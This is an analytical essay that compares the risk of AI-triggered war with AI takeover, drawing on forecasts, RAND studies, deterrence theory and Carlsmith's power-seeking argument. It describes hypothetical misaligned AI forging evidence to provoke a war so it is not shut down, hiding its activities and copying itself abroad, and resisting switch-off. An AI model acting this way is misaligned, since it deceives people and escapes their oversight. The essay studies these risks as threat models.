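For 2030, the nuclear experts' figure for catastrophe is about three times the AI experts' figure, but by 2050 the AI experts' figure is higher. If both figures changed in a straight line between those dates, they would cross at about 2036. So a defence planner with a five-year budget could put nuclear war first and a researcher who cares about the whole century could put AI first, even if both accept all four forecasts.

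Those forecasts came from two different groups, but the superforecasters answered both sets of questions. They thought nuclear catastrophe more likely than AI catastrophe at every date, although the ratio narrowed from 50 to 1 by 2030 to about 2 to 1 by 2100. They also thought nuclear extinction ten times as likely as AI extinction by 2030, but they thought AI extinction three times as likely as nuclear extinction by 2050.

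Nuclear weapons already exist, and forecasters expected the danger from them to stay fairly steady. The nuclear experts' median forecasts work out to a risk of about 0.12 percentage points a year until 2050 and 0.09 after that. The AI experts' median forecasts work out to 0.04 points a year until 2030, 0.23 between 2030 and 2050, and 0.14 in the second half of the century. So the AI experts expected the risk to be highest when very capable systems first appear.

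The crossover could come much earlier than 2036 because AI has progressed faster than the participants expected. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares their forecasts with results up to 2025. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of this happening by then, and AI experts 8.6%. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and AI experts 24.6%. But participants who did better on short-range questions did not give consistently higher or lower estimates of long-run risk, so the group's poor record on AI progress doesn't show that they were wrong about how dangerous AI would be.

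The 2026 panel's forecasts depend heavily on how fast AI progresses. If progress is rapid, the median expert gave an AI catastrophe a 1% chance by 2030. In 2022, the nuclear experts gave a nuclear catastrophe the same chance over a period about twice as long, so anyone who expects rapid AI progress could reasonably put AI first already. If progress is slow, the panel's figures are 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100, all below the nuclear experts' figures for those dates. Two people who agree about how dangerous each kind of AI would be may therefore rank the dangers differently because one expects faster progress.

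Extending the period past 2100 also raises the estimated risk. After the tournament, participants estimated the chance of human extinction from AI, assuming AGI arrives by 2070. The superforecasters' median was 1% by 2100 and 3% by 2200. They apparently thought that much of the danger would come more than thirty years after AGI, which is further ahead than any defence plan covers.

War tends to rank higher when the period is short and the threshold for harm is low. In October 2024 four members of Samotsvety, a group of forecasters, estimated the chance of a third world war within ten years at 10%, 10%, 12% and 40%, which the group combined into 15%. One of the four treated ten million deaths as the scale of a world war. These forecasts cover all causes of war and don't separate out AI's contribution.

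Some rankings don't depend on the period, though. In a 2026 online discussion, one alignment researcher put the chance of an AI takeover within ten years at 35%. Someone with that estimate would rank takeover above a world war even over that period. A small risk before 2030 is also a poor reason to delay work on it, since alignment research or an arms control treaty may take many years.

### What counts as caused by AI

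The 2020 survey of researchers in AI safety and governance defined AI-caused war as a catastrophe that would not have occurred without developments in AI and whose immediate cause was deliberate human action. A war over Taiwan in which both sides used AI to sort satellite images would not count if the same war would have happened and ended the same way without AI.

A nuclear war that AI brought about could count under both the tournament's nuclear question and its AI question. The nuclear question covered every hostile use of nuclear weapons, and participants listed nuclear weapons among the ways AI might kill so many people.

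To compare AI-triggered war with takeover, an analyst needs the attributable share, which is the fraction of a risk that would disappear without AI. Suppose an analyst gives a nuclear catastrophe this century an 8% chance, but would give it 6% in a world without AI. AI accounts for two of the eight percentage points, so the attributable share is 25%. If the same analyst gives AI takeover a 4% chance, takeover is half as likely as a nuclear catastrophe but twice as likely as one caused by AI. The analyst could truthfully rank nuclear war above takeover as an overall threat and below it as a threat from AI.

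Nobody asked the tournament's participants to forecast nuclear risk without AI, so AI's share of that risk is unknown. On the superforecasters' medians for 2100, AI would have to account for more than 53% of the nuclear risk for AI-triggered nuclear war to be more likely than an AI catastrophe. Participants had talked mostly about other causes of nuclear war, so few of them can have thought the share was that large. For 2030, however, a share of just over 2% would be enough. The calculation is crude because the figure for AI catastrophe covers every way AI could cause one, including deliberate misuse.

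The subtraction hides any wars that AI prevents. Suppose that, without AI, six out of a hundred versions of this century contain a nuclear catastrophe. AI prevents one of these, perhaps because better monitoring reassures two rivals, but causes three catastrophes in other versions, so the total rises to eight. Someone who wants to know whether AI is making the world more dangerous overall needs the net increase of two. Someone trying to prevent AI-triggered wars needs to know that AI caused three, since better design or diplomacy might have stopped each of them.

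"Without AI" also needs a definition. It could mean a world where nobody ever invented AI, where AI stopped improving in 2026, or where it improved more slowly. The 2026 panel provides something like the last of these. Its median forecasts for an AI catastrophe by 2100 differ by about eight percentage points between slow and rapid progress.

The shares attributed to different causes can add up to more than 100%. If a war needs both a crisis over Taiwan and an AI system that misreads a fleet's movements, removing either one prevents it, so each is fully responsible by the counterfactual test. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) keeps its descriptions of how a disaster might happen separate from any accounting of probabilities, partly because causes can operate together.

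### Cases that fit more than one category

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) sorts risks by who or what is mainly responsible: people who misuse AI, AI systems that pursue unintended goals, or interactions within a complex system. It acknowledges that many real risks combine these or are hard to classify. Other authors use different categories, and *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), which reviews a number of such schemes, calls the choice of categories "fairly subjective".

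Suppose an AI warning system mistakes a satellite launch for a missile attack, and a president with ten minutes to decide orders a nuclear strike. Humans chose to fire, but the war counts as AI-triggered if older equipment would have identified the launch correctly. Older equipment also makes mistakes. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported missiles that did not exist, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. If AI produced fewer false alarms but officers trusted it more, the overall risk could rise or fall.

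An alignment researcher would also want to know why the system made the mistake. If its developers had rewarded it heavily for never missing an attack, it might have learned to report doubtful cases as attacks. This would be misalignment in a modest sense, but not a takeover, because the system would not gain or control anything.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) lists preventive war alongside misaligned takeover among the dangers of an AI race. If governments believe that AGI would let its owner dominate everyone else, they have a reason to use force, such as a strike on data centres, to stop a rival from getting it. The resulting war would be AI-triggered even though no AI system had done anything. It might start even if AGI was not close, as long as the attacker thought it was.

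The attacker's motive affects what would reduce the risk. A government that expects its rival to lose control of AGI might call off the strike if the rival could prove that its systems were safe. The same proof would further alarm a government that expects its rival to keep control, because the rival could use a safe AGI. *Against racing to AGI* suggests that some of these risks may be negatively correlated. For example, learning that a misaligned takeover is unrealistic could make catastrophic misuse more likely. The same reasoning seems to apply to preventive war, so progress in alignment might reduce the danger that alignment researchers fear most while increasing one that security analysts fear.

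A misaligned system might also provoke a war between people. Suppose an AI that wants to avoid being shut down sends each of two governments forged evidence that the other is about to attack. The governments go to war, and neither has time to deal with the AI. If the AI then gains lasting control, the event is a takeover, and the war was a means to it. If the AI fails, the event is an AI-triggered war that began with misalignment. Greenblatt includes failed takeover attempts among the things that might kill many people before any takeover succeeds.

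The 2020 survey had no rule for whether a war provoked by a misaligned system belonged under war or misalignment. Its organisers told respondents to leave wars out of the misuse scenario, and to leave the two more violent misalignment scenarios out of the milder one. The immediate cause of a war provoked by a misaligned system would be deliberate human actions, which fits the organisers' description of war, but someone who thinks mainly about misaligned AI would probably have counted it as misalignment. It isn't clear how many respondents had such cases in mind.

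### Wars that lead to loss of control

War can also come first. Most research on AI and war concerns great powers. In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) asked whether other conflicts, including civil wars, proxy wars and wars between smaller states, might matter almost as much, because they could set off a great-power war, help terrorists cause mass deaths or make loss of control more likely.

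Their model of how a small conflict becomes a great-power war multiplies four quantities: how often such conflicts occur, how often great powers join on opposite sides, how often the conflict then escalates, and how often nobody manages to calm it down. They expected AI to make great powers more likely to get involved, increase the pressure to escalate and make conflicts harder to calm, though they noted that AI crisis-management tools could limit the effect.

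Small changes compound quickly in a model like this. As an invented example, if great powers join 10% of conflicts on opposite sides, 5% of those start to escalate and diplomats calm 90% of the escalating ones, one conflict in 2,000 becomes a great-power war. If AI raises the first two figures to 12% and 6% and lowers the third to 85%, the chance rises to about one in 930. AI then accounts for more than half of the risk, even though no figure moved by more than five percentage points.

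Kempkey and colleagues described several ways a conflict could make loss of control more likely. A losing government might deploy a powerful system before anyone has tested it properly. In a long war, it might also run short of trained officials and give AI systems access to military data, the power to issue commands and permission to act without approval. If a system then began to pursue its own goals, foreign inspectors might be unable to see what was happening, identify the system responsible, or reach it safely and shut it down.

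Suppose rebels start a long civil war over land, for reasons unrelated to AI. During the war, the government hands its intelligence and supply operations to an AI system that turns out to be misaligned. The system hides its activities for months and copies itself to computers abroad. If it gains lasting control over humanity's future, the outcome is a takeover, but nobody would have given it so much power without the war. Under the counterfactual test, the war and the AI are each fully responsible.

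The evidence for this route is thin. Kempkey and colleagues called it the most speculative of their hypotheses and declined to put numbers on it. This route also depends on governments and armed groups in smaller conflicts getting hold of very capable AI. Commanders may be more cautious in wartime, because an unreliable weapon could lose them a battle, and satellite images and AI-assisted monitoring may make conflict zones easier to watch. Kempkey and colleagues were more confident that the risk would rise for great-power war and terrorism, but they judged only the direction of the change, not its size.

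Even so, the route is plausible enough to complicate adding up risks. Kempkey and colleagues point out that when several routes to disaster share a driver, especially the spread of AI capabilities, an analyst may count the same risk more than once. Someone who adds a probability for AI-triggered war to a probability for takeover will count twice every AI-triggered war that ends in a takeover.

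## The security case for AI-triggered war, and doubts about it

The argument that AI could cause a war has several steps, and each is open to doubt. AI must change what states can do, or what their leaders believe they can do. That change must leave leaders less time in a crisis, endanger the weapons a state would use to retaliate, or quickly shift power from one state to another. Leaders must then see a reason to attack, or misjudge what the other side will do, and they must accept the risk of retaliation.

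### An early study by RAND

In May and June 2017, RAND held three workshops for specialists in nuclear security and AI on how AI might affect the risk of nuclear war by 2040. Each had 15 to 19 participants. Geist and Lohn (2018) report in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* that participants seemed to agree that advanced AI could severely weaken strategic stability, a condition in which rivals have no strong incentive to provoke each other. They disagreed about how and why, even within each profession.

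At one workshop, participants discussed whether AI could find and target an enemy's nuclear launchers. A group made up mostly of nuclear specialists thought it could. Another group, which included a prominent machine-learning researcher, was more doubtful. It thought states could protect their launchers by deceiving the enemy's AI, because most learning systems are vulnerable to inputs designed to fool them.

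Geist and Lohn argued that AI's effect on nuclear strategy depends at least as much on what adversaries think it can do as on what it can do. A tracking system could make war more likely even if a rival merely believed it worked. They also thought a nearly effective system might be more dangerous than one that already works. One plausible reason is that a state that expects to lose its deterrent soon can still use it.

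Geist and Lohn's example was Status-6, a Russian nuclear-powered underwater drone designed to carry an enormous thermonuclear warhead to the US coast. In November 2015, Russian television briefly showed a slide describing it, which most Western observers thought was a deliberate leak. They saw the drone as a response to American missile defences and to American weapons that might destroy Russia's retaliatory forces. Fear of losing its deterrent had already led Russia to develop an unfamiliar weapon, even though no state could find all of another's launchers.

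Participants also considered AI systems that advise leaders during a nuclear crisis. Good advice could prevent human errors and miscalculations, but many experts worried that an enemy might hack the adviser, corrupt its training data or feed it false information.

Geist and Lohn gave little attention to superintelligence. They expected it to make the world unrecognisable and "either save or destroy humanity in the process", and judged it to have only limited relevance to the future of nuclear warfare. They focused on AI that is very capable but still makes mistakes and is worse than people at some things. The study therefore doesn't show whether the participants feared war more than takeover.

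### Misjudgement in a crisis

AI can make a crisis more dangerous without being superintelligent. In the 2025 collection by Kreps and colleagues, which RAND commissioned with Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, Brundage described a "flash war", named after the stock market's flash crash of 2010. In such a war, each side's automated systems react to the other's and do serious damage before anyone understands what is happening. Brundage thought that even hotlines between governments might be too slow.

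Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist who wrote for the same collection, assumed that wars do not start by accident and considered the historical evidence for this strong. But that evidence comes from a time when people made the decisions, so it may not apply to systems that act without waiting for people to decide.

A nuclear flash war would also require a government to let machines launch its weapons. Rendall and colleagues noted that several countries have promised to keep humans in charge of launches. They doubted that every nuclear power would do so, because the Soviet Union had a partly automated system for ordering retaliation, the "dead hand", and a weaker state that was losing ground might want one too. A flash war therefore seems more likely to begin with drones or cyberattacks than with nuclear missiles.

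Leaders who have plenty of time can still misjudge each other. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon asked why rational governments fight. War is costly, so both sides would do better to agree beforehand on something close to the result they expect from fighting. One answer is that each side knows things about its own strength and determination that the other does not, and has reasons to mislead the other about them.

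In July 1914, Russia's foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military action against Serbia. German leaders paid little attention because they thought Russia was bluffing. In 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could defeat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff put Japan's chances at 50% if it attacked immediately. Japan had much better intelligence and knew how far its army had improved. But the Russians would have had no reason to believe Japanese claims about the army, and revealing the war plan would have made the plan less likely to work.

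AI could make it harder to judge a rival's strength. As Rendall and colleagues pointed out, nobody can count AI capabilities the way they count planes or missiles, and tests of what AI systems can do are often inaccurate. A state might also enter a confrontation without knowing that an enemy had already hacked its forces. Both sides could then go to war, each thinking it would probably win.

Fearon, in the 2025 collection, instead expected cyberattacks to make commanders less confident in any complicated operation, because they couldn't be sure that their own systems were secure. If both sides are equally unsure, this could slightly reduce the risk of war.

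The political scientist Sarah Kreps, whose essay opens the same collection, thought uncertainty was the main danger. She expected the riskiest time to be the years before AGI, when states know that something important is coming but can't tell how close their rivals are. She compared this period with the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union had crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She thought the dangerous period would be shorter if AGI arrived quickly and governments could follow one another's progress. AGI might then help calm crises by simulating how a blockade or sanctions would play out, so that rivals had similar expectations.

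Brundage disagreed because he thought the speed of the race was itself a danger. He noted that the United States and the Soviet Union took a long time to develop ideas such as mutually assured destruction and to build trust between their armed forces. AI could transform the strategic situation within weeks or months. He expected AI to do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027.

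Kreps assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away, but the security practitioners surveyed in 2026 expected it in 2032, which would make the uncertain period much shorter. Her argument would then be reassuring only if rivals could see each other's progress. She assumed they could see some of it, for example through published test results and the amount of computing power in use, but acknowledged that a state that hid its progress might gain an advantage over one that did not. Openness could also make a government more alarmed by showing it how far ahead its rival is.

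### Why a rising power cannot promise restraint

Two governments that know each other's strength perfectly could still go to war if one is quickly becoming stronger. Fearon attributed preventive war to a commitment problem, in which the rising state might promise not to use its future strength but nothing would force it to keep the promise. In *The Causes of War*, a set of university lecture notes, Slantchev (2005) uses the term "time inconsistency" for such problems, in which a promise makes sense today but will not be worth keeping later.

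A simplified example shows how this can lead to war. Two states dispute a territory that yields 1 unit of income in each of ten periods, for a total of 10. If they fight now, each has a 0.5 chance of winning the whole territory for good. If they wait, one state's new technology will reduce the other's chance to 0.1, and the declining state will have to settle for about a tenth of the income, or 1 in total.

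Suppose a war would cause the declining state losses worth 1. If it attacks now, it can expect 5 from the territory, which leaves 4 after those losses. Peace would give it only 1, so it does better by attacking. If the losses were worth 5, attacking would leave it with 0, so it would do better by keeping the peace.

The rising state would also like to avoid a war, so it might offer its rival 45% of the income in every period. If war costs each side 1, fighting now would be worth 4 to each, while this deal would give the declining state 4.5 and the rising state 5.5. But the declining state knows that the rising state could demand about 90% once it became strong. Even if the shift took one period and the rising state gave up all of that period's income, the declining state would expect only 1.9 in total, far less than the 4 it would get from war. A slower shift would give the rising state more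 chances to compensate its rival.

The table shows how the declining state's choice changes with its later chance of winning and the cost of war.

| Chance of winning a later war | Cost of war | Value of attacking now | Value of peace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 20 | −15 | 0 |

If war costs 1, the state has a reason to attack whenever it expects its later chance of winning to fall below 0.4, even if it isn't certain this will happen. Suppose its leaders think the technology might work and reduce that chance to 0.1, and that otherwise the two states will go on sharing the income equally. They have a reason to attack if they think the technology is more than 25% likely to work.

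The last row is closer to a war between nuclear powers, in which the damage from retaliation could outweigh anything the winner gained. Even a state that expected to lose the whole territory would then do better to keep the peace, unless its leaders thought falling behind meant something much worse, such as the end of their country.

Powell (2006) argued that much the same mechanism explains both preventive war and pre-emptive attack, in which a state tries to strike first because its enemy seems about to attack. With AI, a preventive war could begin with a forecast about AGI, but a pre-emptive attack is more likely to begin in a crisis, perhaps because one side thinks the other can now find its submarines.

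Superintelligence might be an extreme case of the commitment problem. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the LessWrong forum, gave a greater than 50% chance that a country developing superintelligence alone would gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning that no other country could effectively resist it. Nobody could then make it honour its earlier treaties. According to the post, other countries might welcome a rival's superintelligence if they could be sure of sharing its benefits, but a promise to share would not be enough to assure them.

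The post suggested that better lie detection could make such promises believable, as could a superintelligence that would refuse to help its own country dominate others. The refusal would be an alignment problem, because developers would have to build it in and convince foreign governments that it worked. Inspections would also be difficult. In the 2025 collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argued that civilian and military AI are so similar that inspectors would need access to a state's military and economic secrets. They proposed that leading states and companies form a "cartel" to enforce standards that make military systems easier to recognise.

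### Whether AI could overturn nuclear deterrence

Fearon's theory explains why a rapid shift in power can lead to war, but he doubts that AI would cause such a shift between nuclear powers. In his 2025 essay for Kreps and colleagues, he used the example of North Korea, which has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy but is quite secure against invasion because it has nuclear weapons. Before nuclear weapons existed, such a state would have been almost helpless against a determined major power. AGI might make a rival enormously rich and greatly improve its conventional forces, but the rival still could not safely invade a country that could destroy its cities.

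Fearon compared wars between major powers before the nuclear age to wrestling matches, which the stronger side usually wins. A confrontation between nuclear powers is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more can win even if its army is weaker. By this reasoning, the declining state's later odds would still be much higher than 0.1 after AGI, at least on matters vital to it.

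To escape this situation, a state would need to destroy all of its enemy's nuclear weapons at once or build an almost perfect defence. Fearon thought neither was likely even with AGI. A disarming strike would have to hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden warheads at about the same time. It would involve thousands of uncertain steps and nobody could rehearse it, so even a very capable AI could not reliably estimate the strike's chance of success.

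The defender could also respond by using decoys, disconnecting its command systems from outside networks, or choosing its routes at random. If AI made the oceans transparent, the great powers could keep missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal or Qinghai Lake, where an enemy's anti-submarine forces could not reach them. A state facing a perfect missile defence could smuggle small nuclear devices into its rival's territory.

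Fearon still saw some risk of war. If AI weakened existing deterrents, the rush to restore them could be dangerous, and in a severe crisis each side might fear that the other was about to strike. He thought a planned first strike was much less likely, and he worried more about small groups with weapons of mass destruction. Fearon, a leading scholar of the causes of war, thus accepted the logic of preventive war but still ranked an AI-triggered war between great powers below other dangers.

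A state that worries about its deterrent is usually better off repairing it than going to war, if it has time. In the 2018 RAND study, participants assumed that armed forces buy new equipment slowly while AI can progress much faster. OpenAI's submarine example illustrates how far defences might fall behind. But better AI would also help the defender. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., 2026), a RAND report, recommended that the US military use AI for deception, among other things. The same techniques could help hide missile launchers.

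In his essay in the 2025 collection, Mueller argued that stability depends less on how close AGI really is than on what leaders believe about it. Fearon may be right that a disarming strike would fail, but a frightened government might not believe it. Mueller thought preventive attack was the path to war most relevant to the race for AGI, especially if one state seemed about to gain sole control of the technology. A state that had already built AGI might also attack to keep its lead.

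According to Mueller, an attack would require leaders to believe in AGI and deterrence to fail, meaning that leaders decided using force was worth the consequences. He noted that China might prefer to let American companies do the expensive work and then copy it, in which case an attack would make little sense. In July 2025 Mueller and three RAND colleagues published "Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't" in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*.

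### Sabotage instead of war

A government can slow a rival's AI programme without starting a war. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argued that major powers already face deterrence based on sabotage, which they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang was then running the data company Scale AI.

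Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state would have reason to sabotage a rival's bid for dominance whether the rival kept control of its superintelligence or lost it. The state might start by spying, then secretly tamper with training data or model weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves. It could then openly launch cyberattacks on data centres and the power plants that supply them. It might eventually use missiles or threaten targets unrelated to AI, although they thought missile strikes would probably be unnecessary.

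*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that a state could not easily protect its AI projects. Burying its data centres might make construction take three to five times as long, and spies and hackers could still get in. The paper argues that each government would expect sabotage if it tried to dominate the others, so none would try. To prevent escalation, it recommends that states make clear how they would respond to different threats, build data centres away from cities and allow inspections.

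The ten-period example shows why sabotage is both appealing and dangerous. Suppose sabotage lowers the declining state's payoff by 0.5 and has an even chance of preserving the current balance. The state gets 5 if sabotage works and 1 if it doesn't, for an average of 3, or 2.5 after subtracting the 0.5. Doing nothing would give it only 1. But if sabotage could also start a war that lowers the payoff by 20, leaving the state with −15, it would be worthwhile only if the chance of escalation was below about 9%.

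A RAND researcher argued in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that the threat isn't credible. Without using nuclear weapons, neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory. Their intelligence about each other's progress would probably be too unreliable to justify starting a war, and there is no obvious point at which to attack. Hendrycks and colleagues could reply that cyberattacks don't require hundreds of missiles, but Rendall and colleagues noted that it is unclear whether cyberattacks would stop a rival's programme.

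Mueller pointed out that cheap attacks are especially hard to deter, because a government may attempt one even when it will probably fail. Threats of retaliation work less well when the victim can't be sure who was responsible. Mueller suggested that states might also make their AI industries harder to damage, or reassure other states, for example by sharing technology, to make an attack less attractive. Strong security measures, however, could slow down the work they are meant to protect.

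*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a RAND working paper by Burdette and Demelash, examines which conditions would make preventive attack more likely. Burdette and Demelash rated the chance of such a conflict much lower than Hendrycks and colleagues did. Import AI, a newsletter about AI research, reported that the odds in their analysis depended heavily on whether leaders believed that AGI would be extremely powerful. The newsletter presented this as a dilemma, because warning governments about powerful AI could make them more likely to attack.

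In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, RAND researchers Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommended a strategy for the United States that did not depend on winning the race to AGI or stopping it. They advised the country to make its AI industry more resilient and to prepare for rivals' AI-enabled weapons. Its priority would be to avoid a strategic disaster on the way to AGI, however the technology developed. If a country can survive falling behind for a time, it has less reason to attack a rival that is ahead.

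### Taiwan and the view from Beijing

The historian Niall Ferguson is much more worried about preventive action than most of the RAND researchers. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, Ferguson (2026) called geopolitics the most serious danger of AI, ahead of unemployment, financial instability and criminals getting new weapons. He argued that China's leaders could reasonably fear an American cyberattack and might act before the United States grew stronger.

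Ferguson's main example was Mythos, an Anthropic model that had found serious weaknesses in widely used software. Anthropic estimated that others would match it within six to eighteen months. Ferguson compared the situation to 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had nuclear weapons. He thought China's most obvious move would be to take control of Taiwan, which makes nearly all the world's most advanced chips. China might begin by demanding customs duties on Taiwan's imports and challenging the United States to intervene.

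A temporary American lead gives China reason to worry about an attack before it catches up, but less reason to start a preventive war. If China can catch up within eighteen months, it has less to gain by fighting now. The motive would be much stronger if Chinese leaders expected the lead to last or grow rapidly.

Ferguson also thought that press reports had exaggerated AI's part in the 2026 American war against Iran but would frighten America's rivals anyway. Geist and Lohn described this effect of perception in 2018. But Ferguson's evidence about what Chinese leaders think is limited. He cited an article by the head of China's Ministry of State Security about the risks of new technology, which does not show that China plans to seize Taiwan.

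*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a paper from the AI policy think tank IAPS, notes that influential people in China appear more sceptical than Americans that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. Sceptics would have little reason to attack American data centres. But China is likely to follow American progress closely, and the United States probably can't keep its technical advances secret from Chinese spies, so Chinese leaders could change their minds quickly.

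Rendall and colleagues doubted that AI would lead to a preventive war. Politicians may see superintelligence as science fiction, and an attack might not destroy a rival's programme. The rival would also have nuclear weapons, and leaders would struggle to justify risking nuclear war over an activity that looked harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, and leaders might do so again if a rival's AI were clearly improving itself rapidly. An AI race could also make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into a war, even if neither side was trying to stop the other's AI programme.

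Historical cases also give reason for doubt. Hendrycks and colleagues noted that the philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack took place, although both targets were becoming much more dangerous. States have been more willing to act against weaker countries, as with Stuxnet, a cyberattack on Iran's nuclear programme.

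### How belief in superintelligence affects both dangers

Leaders who expect AI to become more powerful have more to fear from a rival that gets it first. If AGI would only improve a rival's economy and weapons, Fearon's argument suggests that a nuclear power could live with it. If superintelligence could disable that country's nuclear weapons or end its independence, the country might accept much greater risks to stop its development. The prospect of AI this powerful therefore makes preventive war more attractive, and it also makes AI takeover plausible.

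Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the assumptions that might seem to justify a US race to superintelligence also give rivals a reason to fight. These assumptions are that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that states rationally put their own survival first. Katzke and Futerman also argue that a race would make loss of control more likely and threaten liberal democracy.

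Hendrycks and colleagues thought officials afraid of falling behind might accept a 10% or greater chance of losing control of AI. During the Manhattan Project, the physicist Arthur Compton would accept no more than a three-in-a-million chance that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere. Brundage saw signs that competition was already weakening safety precautions. Companies that had once tested models for months before release were allowing outside testers days or weeks, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all said they might relax their safeguards if competitors did.

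Belief in superintelligence could also make governments more careful. Politicians who dismiss it as science fiction have less reason to attack a rival, but Rendall and colleagues noted that they may also underestimate the danger from systems that escape control. A government that takes superintelligence seriously might cooperate on alignment or agree to inspections. Sabotage could reduce the risk of takeover by delaying the most dangerous projects, if it did not start a war.

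AI could cause a war without being superintelligent or trying to take power, through faster weapons, misleading advice or exaggerated fears about submarines. An analyst who expects AI to remain limited can therefore rank war above takeover without believing that anyone will fight over AGI. Someone who expects superintelligence should worry more about both war and takeover, and their ranking may depend on whether a rival government would notice the danger and act before the systems' makers lost control.

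## Whether AI is a tool or an actor

In most arguments about AI-triggered war, AI is a tool that governments own and use. It might find submarines, advise a president or speed up economic growth, but people decide what to do with the results. In the argument that AI could take over, some AI systems are actors with their own goals, which can hide their plans and resist anyone who tries to stop them.

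A tool can still cause a disaster, as when a faulty warning system leads a president to launch missiles. An actor, unlike a tool, may resist when people try to put things right. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith, then at Open Philanthropy, used the example of nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but does not try to spread or to escape the clean-up. A capable AI system with the wrong goals might try to do both. Carlsmith thought that an AI system that did not seek power could do a lot of harm, but that people would probably notice and correct it before it threatened humanity as a whole.

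### AI as a capability that states use

The political scientist Michael Horowitz, who later helped edit the collection by Kreps and colleagues, described AI as a tool in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018). He argued that AI is less like a missile or a tank than like electricity or the internal combustion engine, and called it an "enabler", a general technology that improves many others. Much the same image-recognition method can tag holiday photos or, in the Pentagon's Project Maven, analyse drone video. Armed forces could also use AI to steer vehicles without supervision, or to make forecasts that direct commanders and other machines.

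If AI is like electricity, its effects depend largely on the organisations that adopt it. Horowitz's example was the aircraft carrier, which the British navy invented in 1918. Britain was the best in the world at using battleships, so it first saw carriers as a way to launch spotter planes for its battleships. The American and Japanese navies instead used carriers as mobile airfields and transformed naval warfare.

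Horowitz expected AI's effect on the balance of power to depend on where its important military uses came from. If private companies developed them, they would spread quickly and no country would keep a lead for long. If they came from military research, or needed computing power that only a few could afford, the leading powers would gain more. In both cases the competition is between states, and the software has no interest in the outcome.

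Horowitz mentioned the possibility of a superintelligence taking over the world. He set it aside because narrow systems were the most likely to affect armed forces over the next two decades, and because experts disagreed about whether AI that outpaced humans was near or hundreds of years away. He limited the article's scope for these reasons and did not argue that a superintelligence would stay under control.

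Timing has become a weaker reason for leaving out takeover since 2018. Horowitz's typical example of AI then was AlphaGo, a program that can only play the board game Go. In 2026, Rendall and colleagues wrote that AI coding agents had taken on a crucial role in developing AI. A security analyst who leaves out takeover today needs another reason, such as evidence that developers can keep general-purpose systems under control.

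Comparing AI to electricity doesn't rule out actors, however. Most AI could remain a tool while a few systems pursued their own goals. Carlsmith expected this kind of mixture and thought the tools might help people manage the risk from the actors.

### AI as a party with goals of its own

Carlsmith defined the kind of system that could be an actor in this sense by three properties:

- **Advanced capability:** it outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring power in today's world, such as scientific research, military strategy, hacking or persuasion.
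- **Agentic planning:** it makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world.
- **Strategic awareness:** its model is good enough to work out what would follow from gaining or losing power over people, including what would happen if they tried to switch it off.

He called these APS systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware. AlphaGo plans, but it models nothing beyond the Go board. A thermostat keeps a room warm without planning. A language model that writes an excellent plan for a coup because a user asked for one is still a tool, unless it is using the plan to pursue its own objective.

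An APS system need not be better than people at everything, and it could consist of many smaller programs working together. Rendall and colleagues added that it need not be conscious, because developers already train AI to follow complicated strategies whether or not it experiences anything.

Money, computing power and continued operation would help a system achieve almost any goal. Alignment researchers use the term "instrumental convergence" for the tendency to seek such things whatever the goal. For example, a system that aimed only to finish a research project would have some reason to acquire more computers and to stop anyone from switching it off before the project was done.

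An APS system might also be harder to deter than a state. Carlsmith noted that misaligned AI might lack the "return address" that retaliation requires, could keep backup copies of itself, and might survive conditions that kill people. Humans would have advantages too, because they built the world's infrastructure for their own use.

### The takeover argument step by step

Carlsmith divided the argument for takeover into six premises about the period up to 2070 and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones were true. The table gives his 2021 estimates and their running product.

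| Premise | Probability if the earlier premises are true | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do enormous damage | 65% | 14% |
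| This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5% |
| Losing power in this way is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5% |

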